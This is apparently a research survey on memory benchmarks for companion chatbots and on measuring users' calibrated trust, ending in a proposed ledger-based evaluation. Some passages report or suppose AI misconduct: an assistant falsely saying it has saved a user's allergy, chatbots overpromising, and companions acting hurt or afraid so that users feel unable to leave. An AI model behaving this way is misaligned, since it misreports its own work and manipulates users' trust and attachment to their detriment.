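Even 3.4% may be too high. One person read the ten messages before each of the 40 and found that in 25 cases those messages already contained what the reply needed. Excluding those cases lowers the rate to 1.3%. At either rate, these users needed information from the past far less often than recall benchmarks require it.

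However, the procedure looks for messages that refer back, and a reply can depend on earlier conversations even when the message doesn't mention them. If a user who has mentioned a nut allergy asks for a cake recipe, the first step would probably find nothing to look up. The same is true when a student who agreed to get only hints writes "I'm stuck on number four." The 3.4% is therefore weak evidence of how often an allergy or a standing agreement should affect a reply. People may also refer back less often if their companion remembers badly, so the rate could differ in another app.

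When users referred back, they often referred to the companion itself. Of the 40 messages, 17 concerned the companion's past behaviour, 13 concerned facts about the user, and 10 concerned a specific earlier exchange. In eight of the 40, the companion had only just shown the behaviour the user mentioned. Across the random and enriched samples, 65 of the 404 items concerned the companion's past behaviour.

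A companion can correctly recall its old manner without keeping it, so Behnam and colleagues go too far in suggesting that these 65 items, like the simulated conversations in ANCHOR, test whether a companion keeps the same character. No score measures whether the companion kept a promise either.

### How a pooled score hides failure

Across the 404 items, the furthest message an item depends on is a median of 2,157 messages back, and the nearest is a median of 450 back. For comparison, an entire LoCoMo conversation averages 588 turns. The two heaviest users supply 336 of the 404 items, so these medians mostly describe those two users.

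A 128,000-token window would hold everything needed for 45.3% of the items, and a one-million-token window would be enough for all of them. A system with a smaller window has to search, and the way researchers evaluate the search can give a useless method an excellent score.

A system that always returns the five most recent messages would find a needed message for 95.9% of the 1,477 items that require any earlier message. But it would find the distant material for only about nine (2.2%) of the 404 items that depend on something outside the current thread.

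Part of the explanation is that 1,073 of the 1,477 items need only the recent thread. If the method succeeded on all of these and on nine of the distant items, it would score 73.3% (1,082 / 1,477). The reported 95.9% corresponds to about 1,416 successes, so at least 343 distant items must have been counted as successes. The pooled score apparently accepts any message in an item's recorded context, including a recent one. In the cosmetics example, a system could get credit for returning the companion's previous message without finding what the user had said the day before.

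Keyword search scores 23.6% on the pooled items and 24.8% on the distant ones. On the pooled items, returning recent messages looks about four times as good as keyword search, but keyword search is about eleven times as good at finding distant material.

### Can a system tell when to look back?

A system could avoid many unnecessary searches if it could detect which messages need the past. Behnam and colleagues tested whether a model could do this when shown each message and the three before it. They scored the results with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen message that needs the past higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. For example, two messages that need the past and three that don't form six pairs with one of each kind. A detector that ranks five of those pairs correctly has an AUROC of 5/6,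 or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

The detector scored 0.530 against messages that refer to nothing earlier and 0.548 against session openers, neither clearly better than chance. On its intended task, separating the 40 messages from the rest of the random sample, it scored 0.601. At the chosen threshold, it correctly flagged 6 of the 40 and wrongly flagged 40 others.

That is poor, but still somewhat informative. About 13% of the flagged messages needed earlier conversation, compared with 3.4% of all messages, and the AUROC rose to 0.715 when the researchers excluded cases where the last ten messages contained the answer. All these estimates are rough because there were so few positive cases.

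The researchers also tried using the strength of the best keyword match as a signal that the past was needed. This scored 0.546 on real messages and 0.696 on test questions written about the same conversations. They attribute the difference to written questions sharing more words with their evidence. A system tuned on such questions may therefore seem better at detecting when to search than it would be in use.

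### What causes misfires?

The researchers then had one model, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, reply to the messages with different amounts of context. Another model judged whether each reply mentioned a specific detail about the past that the user's message hadn't supplied. The table shows how often this happened:

| Context supplied | Nothing earlier needed (120 messages) | Past needed (404 messages) |
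|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Three preceding messages | 46.7% | 34.7% |
| The messages recorded as relevant to the item | 29.2% | 69.8% |
| Ten preceding messages | 54.2% | 47.5% |
| Ten keyword matches, labelled "retrieved memories" | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| The same ten matches, labelled "earlier messages from this chat" | 50.8% | 48.5% |

The first column of figures is the misfire rate. The zero is expected, since a model with no context could only misfire by inventing something. Carefully selected messages led to fewer misfires (29.2%) than keyword matches (60.8%). The paper's main text attributes the 60.8% to supplying messages without regard to the user's message, but its detailed results show that a keyword search chose the supplied messages. The ten preceding messages are the closest to unselected context, with a misfire rate of 54.2%.

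A reply that picks up a detail from a minute ago counts as a misfire, just like one that brings up a divorce from March, so these rates don't show how often a companion would annoy its user. The study also used only one small model, and newer ones may misfire less often.

The model used the past more often under the label "retrieved memories" than under the neutral label, by 10 points when nothing earlier was needed, 11 points on session openers, and 14 points when the past was needed. The label probably prompts the model to use the material. But the keyword matches were ordered by relevance under that label and chronologically under the neutral one, which may account for some of the difference. Relabelling the ten preceding messages, which kept their order, had no clear effect.

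### Better replies without better memory

More context can improve replies for reasons unrelated to long-term memory. On a scale from 0 to 2 for how well a reply matched the reference, replacing the three preceding messages with the recorded ones raised the average by 0.108 in the random sample. If π is the share of messages that need the past, and g₁ and g₀ are the average gains for messages that do and don't need it, then:

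average gain = πg₁ + (1 − π)g₀

Here π is 0.034, g₁ is 0.125 and g₀ is 0.107. The first term is about 0.004 and the second about 0.104, so 96% of the improvement came from messages that didn't need the past. This can happen because the recorded context also includes the recent messages that the reference reply used. That context also came with the heading "relevant memories", and the study didn't measure the heading's effect separately.

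Long-term memory can still make a large difference when it is needed. The gain was 0.455 on the 167 items whose reference reply used distant material. Providing ten keyword matches as context was no better overall than providing none. A system that retrieves the wrong memories may lose most of the benefit of long-term memory.

### Limits of the RealCompanion data

Ten people who chose one company's companion app can't represent users of such apps, let alone people who use an assistant for work. Three of the ten sent no messages that depended on earlier conversation, so the results for those messages come from seven people at most.

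Models made most of the labels. A separate model audited them, and people checked some of its findings. The human checkers found no faulty references or reference replies in 119 items that the auditor hadn't flagged. The dataset also includes 3,235 usable written questions, which have more problems. Before repairs, 51.3% of the questions had a content defect. The paper gives two figures for the rate after repairs, 28.8% and 3.8%.

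Problems with the labels also weaken one of the paper's main claims, that AI systems infer more about people than those people revealed. Three agent systems read each person's history and wrote a profile of their character. They recovered 86% to 89% of the reference profiles' content, but only 56% to 59% of what they wrote matched those profiles. However, the process that created the reference profiles had cut off much of its input for long histories. In the four longest histories, that same process had found support for 83% to 94% of the personality traits that the systems were penalized for adding.

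To protect the users' identities, the researchers had a model reword every message while keeping its content. They didn't measure how this affected the results. Keyword search is especially sensitive to this, because rewording can remove words that two messages shared or introduce new ones.

The conversations include disclosures about health, family and distress. All ten users consented, and the terms of release prohibit profiling, identifying or targeting anyone. But the project's only ethics approval came from a committee at the company operating the app, and no independent review board was involved. An outside review would have been especially valuable for material this personal.

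The benchmark doesn't cover empathy or the users' values. It also includes no statements from the users about how they saw the relationship, which interviews and surveys can provide, so it can't show whether anyone trusted the companion too much or too little.

### Other datasets with real material

*REALTALK* (Lee, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) contains messages from ten young adults in the United States, who were recruited to message each other in pairs for 16 to 21 days. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes 2,500 dialogues from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses real companion chats to create simulated users, who then talk to the chatbot being tested.

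| Dataset | What is real | What researchers or models added | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealCompanion | Complete conversations with a companion, reworded | Labels and reference replies | 36 to 120 days |
| REALTALK | Messages between recruited people | A minimum of 50 messages a day, and memory questions | 16 to 21 days |
| AlpsBench | Conversations with a chatbot | Test requests, written by GPT-5.2 and checked by people | 6 to 249 turns |
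| CompanionBench | Events and histories behind the users, and messages used to train the simulator | Rewritten personas and all the test conversations | 20 turns, sometimes with a summary of earlier sessions |

REALTALK is the most directly comparable to generated data, because its ten conversations are about as long as LoCoMo's and follow a similar format. LoCoMo's generated speakers showed a narrower range of emotions than the real participants and far more empathy, even when the subject was unpleasant. The generated speakers often sounded close from the start, while the real pairs became closer gradually. The real participants also sent several messages in a row and sometimes left a message unanswered for more than a day.

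These comparisons rely on automatic measures of emotion and empathy, and people who have to send 50 messages a day may not chat quite naturally. Still, a chatbot trained on LoCoMo's speakers, or judged against them, may become too warm too early.

The participants' manner also depended on whom they were talking to. Each person had two conversations, and some expressed emotion quite differently in each. The pace at which they grew closer varied most. A test of persona drift should allow for this kind of change too.

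Real and generated conversations gave similar results on memory for facts. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions that required facts from several sessions. It answered 51.9% correctly when it could read the full conversation and 26.6% when it had only notes on the main events. GPT-4o is an old model, but session summaries in LoCoMo similarly lost detail.

### Hints and role-play in real chats

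Invented users tend to state facts about themselves plainly, while real users often only hint at them. In AlpsBench, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 55% of the directly stated information but only 0.3% of the information it had to infer. DeepSeek-V3.2 recovered 54% and 47%. Xiao and colleagues deliberately kept users who revealed something indirectly, so AlpsBench doesn't show how common such hints are.

Real users also write fiction and play roles. An assistant writing a CV for a middle-aged professional who once pretended to be a student should leave out the student's details. GPT-4.1-mini avoided this kind of mistake in 26.0% of cases without a memory system. Its score fell with all seven memory systems tested, and the best reached only 22.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, scored 83.6% without a memory system.

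The memory systems also lowered the emotional quality of GPT-4.1-mini's replies. In English, the model scored 2.79 out of 5 without a memory system and at most 2.68 with one. It scored 3.21 when the researchers gave it the correct memories directly, so the systems presumably stored or selected the wrong material.

AlpsBench also tests whether a model respects limits that the user set earlier, such as a request to leave certain information out, which is close to a standing agreement. GPT-4.1-mini scored 79.0% alone, 85.0% with A-Mem and 72.7% with EverMemOS. EverMemOS lowered the score even though it was by far the best at using facts about the user, with 72.5% compared with 28.9% for A-Mem. However, models wrote the test requests, and the researchers selected dialogues by number of turns rather than by how long the user had been coming back.

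### Trust and overpromising in CompanionBench

CompanionBench comes closest of the four to scoring a relationship. Each simulated user has things to reveal at three depths, from surface remarks to a core fear, and opens up further only if the chatbot replies well. In one case, a woman says she is terrified of getting married next year. She says more if the chatbot recognizes that she fears losing control of her life, but withdraws if it cheerfully tells her that such nerves are normal.

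Liu and colleagues tested 28 chatbots with 500 simulated users in Chinese and English. They scored the depth of users' disclosures as 0 for surface, 1 for middle and 2 for core. The average greatest depth ranged from 0.96 to 1.43, and only about 2% of the chatbots' messages earned deep trust. The researchers acknowledge that these results partly reflect their strict rules and the 20-turn limit. The training data had few real examples of chatbots earning deep disclosure, so they generated more. The test measures chatbots against one particular theory of trust, and no human counsellor took it for comparison.

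Trust here means willingness to confide, which isn't the same as calibrated trust. A user might tell a chatbot their deepest fear and still be wrong to rely on its advice. The benchmark does penalize some conduct that would make trust undeserved. Judges lower a chatbot's score if it ignores the summary of earlier sessions or brings up the past intrusively. They also flag promises the chatbot shouldn't make, and overpromising was the most common fault among the most serious ones. The benchmark can't check whether the chatbot kept a reasonable promise, because the conversations end after 20 turns.

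## Surveys, interviews and longitudinal studies of trust

CompanionBench infers trust from how much a simulated user confides in a chatbot. Researchers who study real people can ask them about trust or observe their behaviour, but these methods may measure different things. Trust is the user's attitude towards the system. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on an answer without checking it. Trustworthiness is how well the system would serve someone who relied on it.

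A user tells an assistant that a friend has a shellfish allergy, and a month later asks for help cooking for that friend. The user trusts the assistant if they expect it to take the allergy into account, and relies on it if they cook its recipe without reading the ingredients. The assistant is trustworthy in this respect if it does remember allergies. Users may rely on an assistant they don't trust because they are in a hurry, or check every recipe out of caution even though the assistant never makes a mistake.

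### What trust involves

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) give a widely used definition of trust from workplace research in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They stress that predictability isn't enough. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees won't risk bringing any. A chatbot that forgets everything is also predictable, but that alone isn't a reason to trust it.

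In their model, trust depends partly on a person's general readiness to trust and partly on three qualities that the person perceives in the other party:

- **Ability** is skill in a particular area. An assistant may be good at recalling conversations and bad at arithmetic.
- **Benevolence** is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive.
- **Integrity** is keeping to principles that the person finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues include keeping promises and being discreet under this heading.

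Recall benchmarks test one part of ability. Tests of whether a chatbot keeps its promises, and keeps information in the setting where it was shared, come closer to measuring integrity. Benevolence is the hardest to apply, because a chatbot may not want anything and its maker may earn more when people chat for longer. However, this model of trust concerns perceptions, so a user can trust a chatbot because it seems kind, whether or not it is.

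Mayer and colleagues also hypothesize that, among people at work, integrity matters most to trust early in a relationship and benevolence matters more as the two parties get to know each other. If this also holds for chatbots, long-term users will increasingly base their trust on benevolence, the quality that is hardest for them to check.

The philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* starts from our need to leave things we care about with other people, such as a stamp collection or a rubber tree while we travel. Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance because someone who trusts can be betrayed, not just disappointed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a chair, which we rely on not to collapse, though many philosophers would deny that we trust it.

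If a companion chatbot forgets that a user's father has died, the user may feel let down in a way they wouldn't by a broken chair. This suggests that the user trusted the chatbot in Baier's sense, rather than just relied on it, even if software can't betray anyone. Counting how often the user checked its answers wouldn't measure this kind of trust.

### When high trust is a bad result

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, treat trust as an attitude that influences reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or decide that setting it up is too much trouble. (Mayer and colleagues' definition is closer to an intention. A questionnaire based on it would ask whether people are willing to let the assistant book a table, while one based on Lee and See's would ask whether they expect it to get the booking right.)

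Two disasters followed from too much trust in automation. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and didn't take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A survey taken an hour before either accident might have shown excellent trust scores. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

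Lee and See divide poorly calibrated trust into overtrust, which exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust, which falls short of them. They use the term "resolution" for how well a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

For example, suppose an assistant correctly recalls 95% of household details but only 70% of medicine doses. Three users estimate how often it will be right:

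| User | Household details | Medicine doses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Ben | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Cleo | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Ana has the highest average trust, but only Ben's trust is calibrated. If each of them asks about 20 doses, the assistant will get about six wrong for each person. Ana may act on all six, while Ben has a reason to read the label. An update that made Ben as trusting as Ana without improving the assistant would raise average trust and make Ben less safe.

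The three users' answers can be compared with the assistant's accuracy because both are on the same scale. Most questionnaires instead ask users to rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7. A score of 6 may indicate more trust than a score of 4, but neither shows whether the user trusts the assistant too much.

### Four weeks with an unfamiliar chatbot

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, studied how people's attitudes to a companion change over repeated conversations. They first surveyed 303 adults in the United States who used the companion apps Replika or Character.ai. The survey had 22 measures in four groups:

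- how people saw the companion, including its intelligence, its safety and its capacity to think and act
- how far they experienced it as a social partner
- how much they engaged with it and confided in it
- how it affected them, including attachment and signs of dependence

The researchers tested 840 possible chains of influence, each running through the four groups in that order. All were statistically significant except those that included the sentiment of what people disclosed. But about half of the chains remained significant when the researchers swapped the two middle steps, which makes the results weaker evidence for the proposed order. A single survey can show that these attitudes are correlated, but not which came first.

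In the second study, 110 of the same people chatted once a week with Study Bot, a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1, and answered the same questions after each chat. From the second week on, Study Bot received the earlier conversations as context. 84 people remained by the fourth week.

The table shows how much higher people rated their own companion than Study Bot, in points on a seven-point scale:

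| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Capacity to think and act | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Feeling of being with a friend | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that attitudes to Study Bot began to converge with attitudes to people's own companions in the third week. The gaps did shrink after the second week, but most only returned to about their first-week size. Depth of disclosure was an exception, with a clearly smaller gap in the fourth week than in the first. The two differed significantly on 8 measures in the first week, 18 in the second, 16 in the third and 9 in the fourth.

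People may have given Study Bot the benefit of the doubt at first, noticed its limitations in the second week and then grown used to it. Alternatively, those who disliked it may have left. The researchers acknowledge that less engaged participants were more likely to drop out, which may have exaggerated the effects.

They also predict that ratings of Study Bot would match those of people's own companions after two to four more chats. The prediction comes from a U-shaped curve fitted to four weekly results. The curve keeps rising, so it also implies that people would soon prefer Study Bot to the companion they had chosen, which seems unlikely.

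None of the 22 measures is a trust scale, although the researchers' discussion lists trust among the effects such a chatbot can have. Some of the measures are related to trust. Intelligence resembles perceived ability, and confiding in a chatbot involves the kind of vulnerability that Mayer and colleagues describe. But the researchers didn't check whether what Study Bot said was correct or whether people acted on it, so the study can't show whether people's attitudes were justified.

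On every measure, people who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate Study Bot highly. The researchers call this a carry-over effect, and it may be the result that matters most for calibrated trust. If trust carries over in the same way, users may give a new assistant trust that only the old one had earned.

### What users noticed about continuity

*Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Auri, a companion that people message like any other contact. Its software simulates a daily life and a changing mood. For example, a demanding activity makes Auri sound more subdued, and after a night's rest it sounds livelier and refers back to the day before.

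The researchers describe a 21-day study, but no participant used Auri for that long. One group of 54 people took part for 14 days and another group of 42 for seven. All were aged 18 to 26.

Of the 18 participants interviewed, 17 mentioned that Auri remembered past conversations and preferences, and 14 mentioned its stable personality and tone. Participants said the memories made Auri feel like the same being from one session to the next. Sixteen described breaks in continuity, such as forgetfulness or a sudden change of mood, mainly with the comparison version. One called a shift from sad to happy "jarring".

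The comparison version had no simulated moods or activities, but it remembered facts across sessions, so the complaints about forgetfulness are a little surprising. Its memory may have worked badly, or people may mistake an abrupt change of tone for forgetting. Either way, the interviews suggest that users judge continuity by manner as well as by recall.

The ratings provide weaker evidence. In the seven-day group, people rated how their mood changed after using each version, on a five-point scale where 3 meant no change. The average was 3.24 for the comparison version and 3.67 for the full one, but people used the comparison version for only two days and the full one for five.

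In the 14-day group, some people started with a version of Auri that had no simulated emotions and got the full version in the second week. Their ratings of mood change rose from 3.20 to 3.93. Ratings from people who used the full version in both weeks rose almost as much, from 3.17 to 3.83. Familiarity could therefore explain most of the improvement.

Qin and colleagues write that stability builds trust, and some of the interviews make this plausible, but the study had no trust scale. Participants also had little reason to rely on Auri. They mostly used it to fill spare moments or chat about feelings, and "support and care" made up only 8.6% of the uses they selected in the first week. People can enjoy a companion without depending on it for anything important, and the same limit applies to the engagingness ratings in MSC.

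### Memory errors and repairs

Neither study can isolate the effect of memory on trust, because Study Bot always received the earlier conversations and both versions of Auri in the seven-day comparison remembered facts. An experiment that switched memory off for some users would test this effect more directly, if it also measured what users relied on.

The two studies also didn't stage a memory error followed by a repair. Baier, in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, called trust "easily wounded and not at all easily healed". With an assistant that apologizes fluently, the danger may instead be that users trust it again too easily.

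Suppose the assistant suggests prawns for the friend with the shellfish allergy. The user objects, and the assistant says, "I'm so sorry, I've saved that now." If it has saved the allergy, the user has some reason to trust it again. If it never called its memory tool, as in some of the replies that Tang and colleagues tested, the apology has restored the user's trust even though the allergy still isn't saved.

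A survey straight after the apology could give the same result in both cases. The difference would appear only when the allergy next mattered, and a calibrated user would keep checking recipes until then. In the workplace model, the prawns are a failure of ability, while the false assurance is a failure of integrity, which users can't take into account if they never discover it.

### ZifaMem and emotional continuity

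Studies with people are slow, so developers sometimes use an LLM judge to assess the emotional side of memory. In *ZifaMem*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a memory system for companions made by ZifaCorp, which employs several of the researchers. The paper emphasizes "emotional continuity", which suggests a companion that stays aware of a user's feelings over weeks or months.

The test was much narrower, using 52 items from AlpsBench. In each item, a model reads an earlier dialogue and replies to a new message, and an LLM judge scores the reply's emotional intelligence from 1 to 5. Four models averaged 3.70 when they received the full history as text, and ZifaMem's organized memories raised the average by 0.42 points, or 11.4%. The improvement was clear for Claude and Qwen but uncertain for the other two models.

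Fang and colleagues, whose study involved no users, say that the score covers whether a reply recognizes and engages with remembered emotions. They acknowledge that they didn't measure emotional consistency across sessions.

They also compared memory systems using one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| What the model received | Emotional intelligence, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Full history | 3.63 |
| Passages found by a simple search | 4.14 |
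| ZifaMem | 4.26 |
| Mem0 | 4.46 |

The sample was too small to show whether Mem0 or ZifaMem was better. The results do suggest that the benefit isn't particular to ZifaMem, since even the simple search scored well above the full history. ZifaMem's own developers ran the test and published these results, which are unflattering to their product.

Fang and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with the Auri study. They added a description of the companion's simulated mood to the prompt and, when the model already had ZifaMem's memories, detected no improvement on any of the five measures. Auri's users, however, often talked about its mood and tone. Both results could be right, since the two systems simulate moods differently. People may also notice a steady manner over several days, which a judge cannot do from one reply.

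A higher emotional score doesn't make a companion more trustworthy. When Gemini used ZifaMem's memories, its accuracy at telling role-play from fact fell by 10 percentage points, probably because the summaries no longer marked some statements as fiction. A sympathetic reply based on something the user once made up could make the user more confident in a memory that had become less reliable.

### Attachment against the user's interests

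A companion chatbot can also encourage trust that benefits its maker more than its user. In *The possibility of sustaining trust*, Baier (1994) treats it as uncontroversial that it is a grave moral wrong to betray trust one has encouraged, for example by breaking a promise. When a chatbot betrays such trust, the responsibility falls most naturally on the company that designed it to seem caring.

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, describe how such designs might cause harm. One cause they propose is training a companion to maximize engagement, as the developers of the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce did. Another is giving users what they want at the moment rather than what they want for themselves. The researchers compare this to offering a cigarette to someone who wants one now but is trying to quit.

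They also worry that relationships with companions have no natural end. Replika users on Reddit have described guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting or ignoring it, and some companions have reportedly responded as if hurt or afraid. One user wrote that they had stopped talking to their Replika for a day after realizing that its existence might depend on them. They wanted to check that it would be all right if they could no longer write to it.

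Such accounts show that this kind of distress occurs but not how common it is, and Knox and colleagues present most of their causal claims as hypotheses for others to test. They also list the risk that a company will discontinue a companion as a potentially harmful trait. Hwang and colleagues asked a larger group of companion users several questions about losing access, such as whether they would become restless or troubled if they couldn't use their companion. The average was 3.50 out of 7 for people's own companions and about 2.9 for Study Bot. These answers concern an imagined loss, and people may be poor at predicting how they would react to a real one.

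The complaints about Auri concern changes people actually experienced, but discomfort at a jarring reply after a few days is much milder than grief at losing a companion of several years. The AI companion users Guo and colleagues interviewed also objected to some accurate memories, so better recall alone wouldn't prevent every upset.

The Auri interviews also show how design can make a system seem benevolent. One participant said that when Auri expressed regret or hesitation, it seemed to be "taking me seriously". Qin and colleagues suggest that occasional signs of need could make users feel needed, but warn that too many could become a burden. They gave Auri a pet-like appearance and added checks for over-dependence to reduce the risk of excessive attachment. A company with other priorities could use the same expressions of regret and need to make it harder for users to leave.

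Attachment isn't harmful in itself. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing the user's life with two alternatives, one without the companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion. For example, a lonely user might be happier with a possessive companion than with none, but worse off than with one that encouraged them to see friends. A satisfaction survey would probably capture only the first comparison, because the user has never used the better companion.

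### What each kind of evidence can establish

The shellfish example shows what each method could contribute:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The user expects the assistant to remember the allergy | Whether the user acts on this, and whether the assistant does remember |
| Behaviour | The user cooks the recipe without checking it | Whether the user trusts the assistant or is just in a hurry |
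| LLM judge | The reply takes the allergy into account and has a suitable tone | How the user interprets the reply and what they do next |
| Accuracy test | The assistant remembers allergies in a known share of cases | Whether the user knows how reliable it is |

To measure calibrated trust, researchers need to know how much users trust the assistant on a given subject and how often the assistant is right about that subject. They can measure users' trust through self-reported expectations or behaviour.

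None of the memory benchmarks covered so far measures whether users' trust matches the accuracy of a system's memory. LongMemEval's abstention questions test only the system, while CompanionBench's disclosure scores cover only the simulated user. The studies of Study Bot and Auri recorded how real people felt, but not how often either chatbot's memory was right.

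## What an evaluation of the relationship would need

An evaluation of the relationship would assess the whole history between one user and one assistant, instead of a single answer. This is worth doing only if an assistant can owe one user something it doesn't owe other users. Philosophers disagree about whether even people have duties of this kind to each other.

### What an assistant owes one particular user

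The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts two duties. Anyone who knows that a stranger's glass contains poison should warn the stranger. Someone who has promised to remind a friend, whenever she starts to drink, that she has given up alcohol for Lent should also speak up, but because of the promise, which nobody else made. *The Possibility of Special Duties* (1986) traces duties of the second kind to an agent's identity, relationships or history, and holds that they bind that agent alone.

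An assistant can have both kinds of duty. It should warn any user about a dangerous dose of medicine, but it should withhold the answer to an exercise only from a student who asked for hints.

Held (1999), in *Feminist Ethical Theory*, describes the ethics of care as a theory that evaluates relations between persons, whereas Kantian and utilitarian theories concentrate on right action. A review of Held's *The Ethics of Care* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes the book's defence of "the claims of particular others with whom we share actual relationships". On this view, someone could find all of an assistant's replies acceptable and still object to what the relationship had become, for example because the user had stopped asking anyone else for advice. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly proposes judging an interaction with an AI by the relational dynamics it produces, without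 first settling what goes on inside the AI.

The rival view, that separate tests of honesty, privacy and reliability are enough, has a respectable basis in philosophy. Henry Sidgwick argued that special claims follow from the general duty to do good, since people count on promises and suffer when others break them. On his account, the history of a relationship only supplies the facts to which general rules apply.

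Some theories of special duties would also exclude chatbots. *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love* (2023) argues that only loving relationships can ground special relationship duties. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) focuses on the developer, whose relationship with the user plausibly brings duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Those duties would be much the same for every user.

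The dispute matters less for test design than it seems, because even if the duty to keep promises follows from a general rule, checking whether an assistant obeyed the rule requires knowing what it promised. Suppose an assistant gets a date wrong, apologizes, says it has corrected its notes and makes the same mistake a week later. A reliability test would count two wrong dates. An honesty test that covered only the apology would find no problem. Someone has to read the two sessions together to see that the assurance was false. The rival view is right that honesty, privacy and reliability are different qualities, and a test can score them separately without adding a score for the relationship itself.

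Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a practical version of the relational claim in *DyadMem*, that two assistants serving the same user may need to behave differently because their histories with that user differ. All 20 models they tested did better with records about the user and how to work with that user than with only general lessons from experience. However, many of the questions target such records, so the result doesn't show how often real users would notice the difference.

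### Designing the sessions

The assistant being tested has to take part in every session, because otherwise it has made no promises to keep and no mistakes to repair. Replaying another model's conversations can also change which memory system looks best. *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) tested ten memory set-ups in live conversations with simulated users, then again on conversations that GPT-4.1 had held. The set-up that came first in the live test came fourth in the replay. The top four live scores were all between 0.26 and 0.29, so chance may explain some of the change in ranking.

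Live sessions bring back the problem that no two systems face the same conversation. DynaMem-Bench, which is part of *EvalMem*, limits this by fixing the events in the user's life, the facts the user must reveal in each session and the questions that test them, while leaving the rest of the conversation free. Live sessions are also slow. In MemPABench, one takes 10 to 20 minutes, so the 94 live sessions for one user and one system take 16 to 31 hours.

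After each session, testers enter every promise, standing agreement, release and deletion request in a ledger, including who owes what to whom, under what condition and until when. They can't write the ledger in advance, because they don't know what the assistant will promise. If a model writes it, they should check the entries. When Tao and colleagues had models update a correct set of records after a session, the open-weight models' deletions matched the annotators' with an average F1 of only 22%.

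The evaluation should test these entries through ordinary requests, without questions that make it obvious that memory is needed. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) studied forty people who wrote to a diary companion for four months, and identified 72 moments when a user referred to an earlier conversation. The user directly tested the companion's memory in only 10 of them. In the other 62, the user repeated something, often with a phrase such as "As I mentioned before".

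With all the earlier messages in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini answered 78.8% of direct questions about the relevant facts. But its natural replies showed memory of the subject in only 22.2% of cases. In one case, a user planned to relax with music the companion had recommended. The model wished the user a peaceful moment without naming any of the artists, although it could list them when asked.

In other test cases, the system should not mention what it remembers. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) is a step towards this, because it tests whether a system can judge if a retrieved memory should influence its answer at all. The relationship test would also include many messages to which the past is irrelevant.

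A probe can alter the history it measures, since the assistant may remember the probe. Li and colleagues avoid this in MemPABench by running each probe on a copy of the assistant and its world, then discarding the changes.

When the assistant makes a mistake, the user should point it out, and the same matter should come up again later. The assistant's apology often includes a new promise, such as "I'll use the right date from now on", which goes into the ledger. The user also needs a memory. MemPABench's simulated users keep notes such as "it tends to over-explain", so a user who has corrected the same mistake twice may react more sharply the third time.

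To measure trust, testers compare the assistant's accuracy on each subject with how many answers users expect to be right, and record which answers users act on without checking.

Two control runs show how much of the result comes from memory. In one, the assistant has its memory switched off. In the other, it has perfect memory, which here means that testers give it the ledger and any other facts it needs. Cheng and colleagues use similar limits to separate memory from general ability:

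normalized score = (S − L) / (U − L)

S is the system's score, U is the score with perfect information, and L is the score expected from random answers. For an assistant's conduct, a run with memory turned off gives a better lower limit than random answers, because the model's default behavior may already match what was agreed. For example, an assistant that shows every draft before sending it by default will comply with an agreement to do so even if it has forgotten the agreement.

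### Four scores

The ledger and the users' estimates are enough to calculate four simple scores:

- **Commitments kept:** K = k / d, where d is the number of occasions on which a commitment came due while it still stood, and k is the number on which the assistant did what it had agreed.
- **Misuse of withdrawn information:** W = w / r, where r is the number of items the user asked the assistant to forget, and w is the number it later used or revealed.
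- **Misfire rate:** M = m / n, where n is the number of messages that need nothing from earlier sessions, and m is the number of misfires among them.
- **Trust gap:** T = (1/S) × Σ |eₛ − aₛ|, where S here is the number of subjects, eₛ is the share of answers on subject s that the user expects to be right, and aₛ is the share that are right.

The trust gap uses users' expectations, not how often they check, because sensible users don't check answers in proportion to the assistant's error rate. If an assistant gets 70% of medicine doses right, a user who knows this should check every dose, not just three in ten. The log of unchecked answers shows how often poor calibration led the user to act on a mistake.

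An assistant can avoid failing the tests of promises and forgetting by agreeing to nothing or remembering nothing. Similarly, an assistant that is always wrong has no trust gap if its user expects it to be wrong. Testers therefore also need to publish recall, accuracy and the number of reasonable requests the assistant declined.

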